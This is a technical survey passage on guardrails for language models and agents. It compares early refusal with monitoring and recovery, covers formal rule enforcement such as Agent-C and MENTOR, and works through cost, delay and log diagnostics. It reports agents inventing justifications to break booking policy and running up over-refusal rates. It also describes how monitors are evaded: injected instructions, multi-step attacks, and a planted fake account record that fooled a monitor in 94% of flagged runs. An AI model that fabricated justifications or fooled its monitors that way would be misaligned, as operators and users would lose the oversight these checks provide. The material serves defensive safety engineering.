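Tests of agents should also let the attacker make tools fail, force a restoration and place text in files. The tester should count duplicate effects, reused approvals and tasks completed with every protection in place. The attacker in *The Detour Is the Danger* never wrote a prompt, so testing with hostile prompts alone would not have revealed the failures in that paper.

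## Establishing what can be guaranteed

Passing a test against attackers doesn't prove that no attack will work, because a proof has to cover every case. Early refusal and recovery also need proofs of different things.

### What each strategy would have to prove

Early refusal makes one decision per request. If $H$ is the set of requests that the system must decline and $D$ is its decision, the claim to prove is

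$$D(q)=\text{refuse}\quad\text{for every } q\in H.$$

A programmer can prove this from the code for a filter that blocks a list of banned phrases. But nobody can write down the set of requests that would lead to harm. Whether the leaflet on cleaning products belongs in $H$ depends on the answer, and Amer and colleagues' theorem rules out a perfect guard for policies that depend on the answer. Even a complete proof would not cover the patient's name on page 40, because the agent finds it only after the decision.

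Recovery requires a claim about a whole process. Let $S$ be the safe set, $F(s)$ the action that the safety filter lets through in state $s$, and $e$ the environment's response. The designer must show that

$$s_0\in S\quad\text{and}\quad f\bigl(s,F(s),e\bigr)\in S\ \text{ for every } s\in S \text{ and every possible } e.$$

The system then never leaves $S$, by the same step-by-step argument as for the Simplex architecture. The guarantee depends on the monitor, the recovery policy and the environment together, so proving that the monitor is accurate is not enough to establish it.

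For free text, this is harder to prove than the claim about one decision, because the state includes what readers know and the response includes what they do next. It is much easier to prove for tool calls, because the tools form a finite list, their arguments have fixed types, and a rejected call has no effect. A program can check the log against a rule such as "no upload before a successful scan".

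Blocking can enforce only some rules about the log. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) relies on the standard distinction between rules that are broken at a definite moment and rules that the agent could still satisfy until the session ends. A monitor can stop an upload without a scan, because the upload itself breaks the rule. If the rule is that the agent must later archive the scan report, a filter can remind the agent or keep the session open, but it can't enforce the rule by blocking a forbidden call.

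Xiao and colleagues also split each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For refunds, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee is that the agent stays within the authorized limit. If the service supplies bad data, the monitor records a failed assumption instead of a violation by the agent.

### Enforcing the order of actions

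Agent-C, a system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, enforces rules about the order of tool calls. Developers write the rules in a small language with terms such as "before" and "after", and software translates them into first-order logic. For the incident report, one rule would be

$$\forall t\,\Bigl[\text{upload}(x,r)\text{ at }t\ \Rightarrow\ \exists\, t'<t:\ \text{scan}(x)\text{ at }t'\text{ found nothing}\Bigr],$$

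where $x$ is the file and $r$ the recipient. A second rule would require an authorization check for $r$. Rules can also use read-only lookups of current data, such as whether an order belongs to the customer who has logged in.

Agent-C records every tool call with its arguments and output. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and sends the record and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true. Agent-C allows the call if some way of finishing the session would satisfy every rule, so an agent may open a file that it must close later. This test is similar to checking membership in a safe set, but it is less strict because it also counts continuations that depend on a favorable result from a later tool call.

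With an open model, the software checks the type of each argument as the model writes the call, then runs the solver once the call is complete. If the call fails, the software rolls the output back to the tool's name and the model tries again. With a model available only through a company's API, the software has to request a new reply. After a set number of failures, it substitutes a harmless call that records an error message for the model. For Qwen3-8B, rolling back only the call used up to 54% fewer output tokens than requesting new replies.

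Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules, it still complies after a call that Agent-C approves is added. Every run that ends normally therefore complies throughout. The proof requires no assumptions about the model or the conversation, so it also covers an attacker who controls everything the model reads, as long as the data the rules use is correct.

The evaluation of Agent-C used τ-bench, in which a simulated customer deals with a shop's or an airline's agent. It included 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, plus 17 hostile tasks for each. With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in 100% of runs.

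| Model and setting | Followed the rules without Agent-C, ordinary tasks | Same, hostile tasks | Completed ordinary tasks within the rules, without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 23.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 47.1% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 78.4% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
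| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 70.6% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 84.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

As with ARGUS, the perfect score mainly confirms that the gate works as designed. The last two columns are more informative because they show that enforcement made the agents more useful. Blocking unsafe actions does not guarantee this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes another τ-bench experiment in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Agent-C's rules closed those routes in its tests, and its retries gave the model a chance to find a permitted action.

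### What perfect conformance leaves out

A system can fully comply with a formal rule that doesn't match the policy it is meant to enforce. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the formal rule that Kamath and colleagues print for it accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking whose card it is. The refund tool may check ownership itself, but compliance with the printed rule doesn't guarantee that it does. Their printed login rule requires only a lookup by email address, so an impostor who knows the customer's email address could pass.

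Translation from ordinary language is a major source of such errors. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues had more success when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the shop's rules from the policy document. With those rules, Qwen3-8B achieved the same conformance and task success as with the handwritten ones. That test covered a single policy, which was already written as explicit instructions.

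The proof also covers only the effects modeled by Agent-C. It assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, but a manager could withdraw the auditor's authorization between the check and the upload. The agent could also read a file with permission and then type its contents into the chat, which no rule about tool calls would prevent.

The theorem also doesn't cover runs that end in an error. The calls in such a run never break a rule about what must come first, but the agent may leave a required step undone, such as closing the access it opened for the auditor.

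### Turning a manual into rules

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of rules and gives the agent more help following them. One language model translates a company manual into temporal logic and limits on arguments. A second model writes test cases from the manual and labels them as compliant or not. A program applies the rules to these cases and compares the results with the labels, and the models make revisions until the two match or the process reaches a limit. Agreement is evidence, but not proof, that the rules are right, since both models can misread the same sentence.

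MENTOR then builds a game between the agent and its environment, much like the one used for a shield, to identify which calls are unsafe and which make progress. In one example, the manual allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. Agents without MENTOR often invented an urgent reason. MENTOR blocks the booking and suggests the same flight in economy. A guardrail without such guidance blocked 50 calls in a row, and the agent never booked anything.

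Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five attempts. On airline tasks, MENTOR raised this rate from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks, Haiku improved only from 23% to 26%. These figures are not comparable with Agent-C's conformance, because unfinished tasks count as failures and all five attempts must succeed. Anand and colleagues did not run Agent-C on their tasks, so neither system has been shown to be better.

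MENTOR's guarantee is weaker in two respects. A language model converts free text, such as a tool's description of a distance, into the facts that the rules use, and an error in this step leads to a wrong verdict. MENTOR also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is open, but in one set of tests this enforcement ended after 25 calls. Without such a limit, an agent that can't meet the duty would never stop.

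### A correct monitor with incomplete rules

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how much general rules catch without being adapted to the application. Five rules required prior approval for destructive actions, disabling protections, payments, sending data out, and operating or reconfiguring a device. The researchers applied them to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in what an agent reads, and STAC, a set of 483 attacks made up of harmless-looking steps followed by a harmful one.

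The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs. These false alarms occurred because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the monitor flagged every payment, whether or not it was part of an attack. A rule fired before the final harmful call in only 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. In another 17.7%, it fired at that call, which would be early enough only if the monitor could block the call.

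Three independently built monitors, one with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks. The other 136 ended in actions that none of the five rules covered, such as changing a calendar. Formal verification therefore did not help the monitor catch attacks that the rules missed.

A more specific rule flagged payments only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's data. This reduced false alarms on banking tasks from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker could defeat the rule by planting one line that looked like an account record. In 94.0% of the flagged runs, that line made the monitor treat the attacker as a known recipient. A proof about a log is only useful if attackers can't write to the part of the log it relies on. The researchers then required the record to come from a lookup that the agent had made, which stopped the planted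 line from working and left detection and false alarms unchanged.

### Predicting a violation from past runs

An agent can build up risk without breaking a rule, as when a household robot turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to collect a parcel. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that such a run will end in a violation. The designer describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state, and recorded runs show how often one state follows another. In the paper's example, 31 of 184 steps from the state with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen led to the stove being on, so the estimated probability of that step is 16.8%.

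These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Software uses the chain to calculate the probability $\hat P$ of never reaching an unsafe state. The monitor intervenes when $1-\hat P$, the predicted chance of a violation, exceeds a limit.

The guarantee concerns the accuracy of the estimate:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat P-P|\le\varepsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\delta,$$

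where $P$ is the true probability. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. An estimated 5% risk could then really be 15%. For driving, this takes 185 to 1,016 recorded runs, and the method treats any change of state that never appears in them as impossible. A stronger version of the guarantee for household tasks takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the monitors they tested. It also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past.

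They measured warning times in a driving simulator, whose driver was not a language model. The table shows three of the seven scenarios.

| Monitor intervenes if the predicted risk exceeds | Warning before collision, left turn | Warning before collision, another scenario | Warning before running a yellow light | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.34 s | 12.57 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
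| 50% | 1.76 s | 23.02 s | 15.84 s | 75% |
| 30% | 23.87 s | 38.66 s | 15.84 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a setting that also flagged every safe drive. At the setting without false alarms, warnings in the seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. The car in the earlier example needs 4 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so a warning of 0.34 seconds would come too late.

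Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also compared stopping with recovery, using a household agent based on GPT-4o mini. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of tasks. Stopping the agent whenever the predicted risk exceeded 10% reduced unsafe runs to 2.6% and task completion to 10.4%. Warning the agent and letting it choose again left 14.1% of runs unsafe and 47.7% of tasks completed. Recovery preserved most of the task completion but was less safe than stopping, partly because the chain models the agent acting by itself and doesn't predict whether it will heed a warning.

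### A safety margin for text

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, prove a guarantee for text by adapting control barrier functions. A classifier scores the model's internal representation of the last token for toxicity. If $\gamma$ is the highest acceptable score, the clearance $h$ is $\gamma$ minus the current score. An ordinary barrier keeps $h$ from becoming negative but allows it to come arbitrarily close to zero. Singh and colleagues keep it above a margin $\varepsilon$ with a barrier Lyapunov function, for example

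$$V(h)=\log\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon},$$

which grows without limit as $h$ approaches $\varepsilon$. With a margin of 0.05, $V$ is 0.69 at a clearance of 0.10 and 3.93 at 0.051. The filter makes the smallest change to the first token's representation that keeps $V$ under control. If $h_c$ is the target clearance, then for suitable starting conditions

$$h(t)\ \ge\ \min\{h(0),\,h_c\}.$$

A run that starts at 0.08 with a target of 0.10 never falls below 0.08.

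The proof treats the layers of a transformer, the network behind most language models, as continuous time in which the filter can act at every instant. A deployed model has a fixed number of layers, so its representations change in jumps, and picking a token at random adds another jump. A barrier that rises steeply near the edge of the safe region can turn back a smooth path, but a jump can cross it. The researchers state that their guarantees don't describe deployed models.

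The classifier must also be smooth, so the filter can calculate how its score will change. Many neural networks aren't smooth. A developer can use a smooth substitute, but if its score differs from the original's by up to 0.02, a margin of 0.05 shrinks to 0.03. The filter must also be able to affect the last token by influencing the first, which a developer would have to verify for each model. As with BRT-Align's classifier, a low toxicity score doesn't make text harmless.

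### Estimating the failure rate by testing

Where a proof is out of reach, developers can bound the failure rate statistically. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. One failure would raise that limit to about 0.47%. Small tests support only weak claims. If Agent-C's 17 hostile shop tasks were a random sample, finding no harm in them would show only that the rate of harm is at most 16%. The much stronger claim for Agent-C rests on its proof.

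Low risks per step also add up. If each step of an agent's work has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. To keep the total below 1%, the risk per step must be about 0.01%, and establishing that takes about 30,000 steps without a failure. Testing 300 complete tasks of 100 steps uses the same number of steps and bounds the risk per task directly, without assuming that the steps are independent.

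These limits hold only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, but attackers choose their inputs deliberately. If one prompt in a million defeats a safeguard, the safeguard has about a 99.9% chance of passing a test of 1,000 random prompts. An attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it and succeed every time. Testers can instead count a whole attack campaign as one trial. If 300 independent campaigns all fail, the success rate of such campaigns is probably below 1%, but only for attackers with the same methods and budget. A proof like Agent-C's doesn't depend on how often an input occurs.

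| Strategy | What can be proved | Assumptions | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early refusal by a fixed rule | The filter declines every prompt that matches the rule | A program can decide every match, and every prompt passes through the filter | Harmful requests that don't match, and danger that appears later |
| Early refusal by a trained model | An upper limit on the failure rate, at a stated confidence | Independent test prompts that resemble real use | Attackers who search for rare failures |
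| Recovery in text, with a barrier | The classifier's score keeps its distance from the limit | A continuous-time model, a smooth classifier and enough control over the last token | Deployed models, and harm that the classifier doesn't measure |
| Recovery in tool calls, with logical rules | Every call that runs complies with the rules | Correct rules, trustworthy records and no way around the gate | Missing rules, free text and duties left unfinished |
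| Recovery with a learned risk model | The estimated risk is close to the true risk | Enough recorded runs, and states that capture the relevant past | Changed behaviour, attackers and corrections that don't work |

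## Choosing and combining the two in one system

Neither early refusal nor recovery is guaranteed to prevent every harm, so a designer has to decide which errors to accept. That decision depends on the harms an application can cause, the information available when each strategy acts, and how serious mistakes and delays would be.

### A procedure for placing checks

1. List the harms, and for each one name the sentence or action that would cause it.
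2. Mark the harms that nobody can undo. For tools, the reversibility classes give a first answer. For text, the harm is irreversible once the user has read it.
3. Ask at each point whether the system could stop there safely. If it couldn't, it needs a recovery policy before it reaches that point.
4. Estimate what the prompt alone reveals. Run the monitor on past requests with known outcomes, first on the prompt and then on the prompt with the answer. If the results are about equally accurate, an early check may be enough.
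5. Put a check just before each irreversible harm. Add an earlier one only if it prevents enough harm to justify its false alarms. Give every check a recovery policy that still works at that point, and a safe final response in case recovery fails.

The estimates in step 4 have to come from the application's own traffic. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the hidden instructions in an agent test, with false alarms on 9% to 10% of harmless cases. Later checks aren't always more accurate. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), Llama Guard raised false alarms on 18.39% of safe tasks when it checked the agent's plan, compared with 2.68% at the earlier perception stage.

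### Comparing expected costs

For a single check, the expected cost per request is

$$C=h\,C_m\bigl[m+(1-m)\,e\bigr]+(1-h)\,C_f\,f\,(1-r)+D.$$

Here $h$ is the share of harmful requests, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. $C_m$ is the penalty for a complete harmful answer, $C_f$ the penalty for losing a harmless one, and $D$ the average penalty for delay. After a correct alarm, a share $e$ of the harm still happens, either because the user has already read some of the text or because recovery fails. Recovery rescues a share $r$ of the harmless answers that the monitor interrupts. For a start gate, which checks the prompt and refuses, $e$ and $r$ are zero.

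The following figures are illustrative. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful. A start gate that catches 90% of these and has a 2% false-alarm rate misses 10 and wrongly refuses 198 harmless requests. A mid-answer monitor that catches 95%, with the same false-alarm rate, misses 5 and interrupts 198 harmless answers. Recovery rescues 80% of the interrupted harmless answers, so about 40 are lost. With both checks, the monitor checks only answers to requests that the gate passed. If it misses 5% of the 10 harmful requests that the gate missed, an average of 0.5 harmful answers get through.

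The table measures cost in lost harmless answers, counts a harmful answer as 50 of them, and ignores delay.

| Design | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers lost | Cost if alarms prevent all the harm | Cost if 10% of the harm comes before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start gate | 10 | 198 | 698 | 698 |
| Monitor that stops the answer | 5 | 198 | 448 | 923 |
| Monitor with recovery | 5 | 40 | 290 | 765 |
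| Gate and monitor with recovery, independent misses | 0.5 | 237 | 262 | 309 |
| The same, but the gate also misses everything the monitor misses | 5 | 237 | 487 | 512 |

If alarms prevent all the harm, adding the gate to the monitor is barely worthwhile. It stops 4.5 more harmful answers but loses 197 more harmless ones. The monitor alone becomes the better design if the gate's false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 2.3%, or if the monitor misses more than about 11% of what the gate missed. A small test could easily fail to detect either change.

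Once about 9% of the harm occurs before the monitor raises an alarm, the gate alone works better than the monitor alone. Using both remains best until that share reaches about 92%, beyond which the monitor's false alarms outweigh the harm it prevents.

A combination that takes less computation refuses only the most suspicious prompts and checks the answers to doubtful ones. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested it with Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. A simple gate allowed answers to 2.4% of harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of harmless ones that sound dangerous. The combination allowed answers to 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones. When the researchers retuned both designs to refuse 4.0% of the harmless prompts, the gate allowed answers to 4.6% of the harmful ones and the combination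 to 3.9%.

This small advantage disappeared on prompts not used for tuning. The best combination there used no answer check. Both designs refused 14.0% of the harmless prompts, although they had been tuned to refuse at most 10%. The answer check read the answer without the request and had no recovery policy, so the experiment doesn't show what recovery could add.

A second check adds more when its errors differ from the first one's. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe on the model's activations and a separate classifier gave attacks less similar scores than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system used 3.5% as much computation as its predecessor.

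### Delay across the whole system

Suppose that each answer has 500 tokens. The start gate refuses 288 requests in the example, saving 144,000 tokens. The monitor raises 293 alarms. If they come halfway through an answer on average and each one triggers a full reset, the system discards about 73,000 tokens. Both amounts are small compared with the five million tokens that all the answers would need.

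Buffering matters more because it delays every user. To keep retracted text off the screen, the buffer must hold the longest passage the system might withdraw, plus the tokens the model writes during the check. In the earlier sentence-check example, that is about 33 tokens, or 0.65 seconds, while a full reset requires holding the whole answer.

| Measure | Extra wait | Requests affected | Total wait |
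|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check of 50 milliseconds | 0.05 s | 10,000 | 8 minutes |
| Buffer for one sentence | 0.65 s | 10,000 | 1.8 hours |
| Holding the whole answer | 10 s | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| Rewriting a harmless answer after a reset | 5 s | 158 | 13 minutes |

Delay can change which design is best. If a 10-second wait is a tenth as bad as losing the answer, holding every answer adds 1,000 to the total penalty. The total is then about 1,290 for a monitor with full resets, 700 for the start gate, and about 355 for a monitor that corrects single sentences in a buffer.

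Commercial tools leave this choice to the developer. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, its service checks text before displaying it by default. A faster mode checks text in the background but can't mask sensitive information. An example configuration from NVIDIA displays text immediately and checks it in chunks of 200 tokens, so at 20 milliseconds per token, a user could be reading for four seconds before the first check starts.

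The monitor's speed depends on the hardware. On one H100 graphics card, the guardrail in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) took 22.2 milliseconds to check one token of a single answer and 23.7 milliseconds to check one token from each of 64 answers at once, so sharing a guardrail among many users adds little delay. But if the model writes a token every 20 milliseconds, a guardrail checking 64 answers at once would be 1.9 seconds behind by the end of a 500-token answer.

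### Fast generation with built-in recovery

Recovery adds little delay if the safety check is part of work the system already does. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds recovery to speculative generation, in which a small draft model writes each passage and a large model checks it. This is faster than having the large model write everything, because the large model can read a whole passage in one pass.

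SafeSpec gets two scores from that pass. The large model rates the passage's correctness, and a small added network estimates its safety from the large model's activations. If the passage is safe but its correctness score is too low, the large model rewrites it. If it is unsafe, the system discards it and inserts a reminder to check for harm and refuse if there is any. The draft model then writes 20 alternatives, and the system keeps the one with the highest safety score, which may still be unsafe.

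If each of the 20 alternatives independently has a 1% chance of being safe, the chance that at least one is safe is 18%. If each has a 10% chance, it rises to 88%. Resampling therefore works much better if the reminder first makes safe alternatives more likely. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over seven kinds of attack, with over-refusal measured on XSTest.

| Method | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
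|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 1% |
| SafeSpec without the reminder | 44% | 6% |
| SafeSpec with one alternative | 27% | 8% |
| SafeSpec | 7% | 10% |
| Separate small guardrail that refuses after the whole answer | 2% | 22% |
| SafeSpec's monitor, refusing at every alarm | 1% | 73% |

The separate guardrail stopped more attacks, but it also refused more harmless requests. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks and the rest resembled the harmless requests in XSTest, SafeSpec would let through 5 more harmful answers than the guardrail and refuse about 1,190 fewer harmless requests. The guardrail would be preferable only if one harmful answer were worse than refusing about 240 harmless requests. This threshold would probably be lower for ordinary requests, which cause fewer false alarms.

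The 73% in the last row is doubtful. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues report an average of 0.32 alarms per XSTest prompt, so at most 32% of the prompts could have triggered an alarm. The two experiments may have used different settings.

On mathematics and science questions, SafeSpec was 2.06 times as fast as the large model alone, while the same kind of speculative generation without safety checks was 2.14 times as fast. With a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the speedup was 1.76 times, the attack success rate 7% and over-refusal 12%. Under attack, Qwen's speed fell to 0.87 times that of the large model alone, because each prompt triggered 3.81 recoveries on average. Attackers could send such prompts just to use up computing capacity, so an operator has to plan for this. None of the seven attacks was designed to defeat SafeSpec's safety score, and one of them also supplied training examples.

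### Where errors enter long agent runs

SafeSpec checks each passage soon after the model writes it, but an agent's mistake can remain hidden for many steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, a language model identified the earliest error that led to the failure, any evidence against it, and the controls that could have caught it.

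Half of the errors occurred within the first 18% of the run. Only 13 arose while the system was setting up the task, mostly because a managing agent passed on a garbled or wrong task description. A filter on the user's prompt would therefore have caught few of them. In 68 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 60 of these the agents either ignored it or acknowledged it and carried on.

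Detecting a problem rarely helped. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but they never completely removed the error. New plans typically kept the false belief that had caused the error. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it after being restored. This fits the finding that AgentRewind succeeded much less often without a summary of the abandoned attempt.

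| Control | Share of runs where it could have caught the error |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| Fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Rules that block forbidden actions | 32% |

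Wang and colleagues judged these shares from recorded runs and did not rerun the agents with the controls in place. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often a control would interrupt a run that was going well. It also consists mostly of question answering and programming in closed test environments, with no lasting effects on outside systems.

Early refusal caused some failures. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent and ended that agent's work. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Software that calls a model needs a defined response to a refusal, such as pausing the task and reporting the refusal.

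### The chat request and the report upload

The procedure gives different designs for the safety leaflet and the incident report.

| | Leaflet on cleaning products | Incident report for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A reader learns how to make toxic gas | Someone without permission receives patient data |
| Point of no return | The essential details appear on the screen | The upload finishes |
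| Is stopping safe? | Yes, except between the description of a danger and the first-aid advice | Yes, at any time before the upload |
| What the prompt reveals | A stated wish to cause harm, but little else | The intended recipient, but not the name on page 40 |
| Early check | Refuse a stated wish to cause harm, and otherwise plan an answer without quantities | Record the task, the recipient and the agent's permissions |
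| Later check | Each sentence, before the user sees it | The scan and authorization for this exact file and recipient, just before the upload |
| Recovery | Replace the sentence and continue with first aid | Redact a private copy and scan it again, or ask a person |
| Final response if recovery fails | Prepared advice to leave the room and call for help | Hold the upload, save the work and report the problem |

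For the leaflet, the sentence buffer delays each reader by less than a second and keeps most of a good answer after a false alarm. A strict start gate would refuse many people who want to avoid an accident.

For the agent, suppose the earlier figures apply to 10,000 uploads, 100 of which would disclose patient data. A check that catches 95% of those with 2% false alarms holds 293 uploads. If a person needs five minutes to review each one, the reviews take about 24 hours. If the reviewers decide correctly, they prevent 95 disclosures, which saves 4,750 hours at 50 hours of work per disclosure.

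### Signs of failure in the logs

A useful log records every alarm, the component that raised it, the time, and what the system did next. Developers should count a guardrail's blocks separately from the model's own refusals, as Zhang, Guan and colleagues recommend in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026). In one of their tests, one system refused all 100 harmful requests and another refused 91. Guardrails accounted for 99 of the first system's refusals and none of the second's.

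| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The guardrail blocks almost nothing, but total refusals look normal | The model's own refusals hide a guardrail that isn't working |
| Harmless requests fail more often than in testing | The threshold doesn't suit the real traffic |
| Alarms come after the text has appeared or the action has finished | The monitor is too slow or the buffer too short |
| The same alarm returns after each recovery | Recovery leaves the cause in place |
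| The agent refuses in text but still calls the tool | Nothing connects the refusal to the tool call |
| A final answer or a "clean" verdict follows a refusal or crash | The software treats a missing result as a success |
| An upload has no matching scan, or happens twice after a rollback | The agent can bypass the gate, or the rollback repeats actions |
| Reviewers approve nearly every request within seconds | People receive too many requests to read them |

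Harmful answers that the monitor misses leave no alarm in the log, and random sampling rarely finds them. In the example with the monitor alone, about 9,700 answers pass without an alarm and 5 of them are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would include any of the 5 at most about half the time. Developers can learn more by regularly sending known harmful cases through a test copy of the whole system. If the monitor still catches 95%, about 5 of every 100 cases will get through, and a clear rise above that means the monitor has become less reliable.
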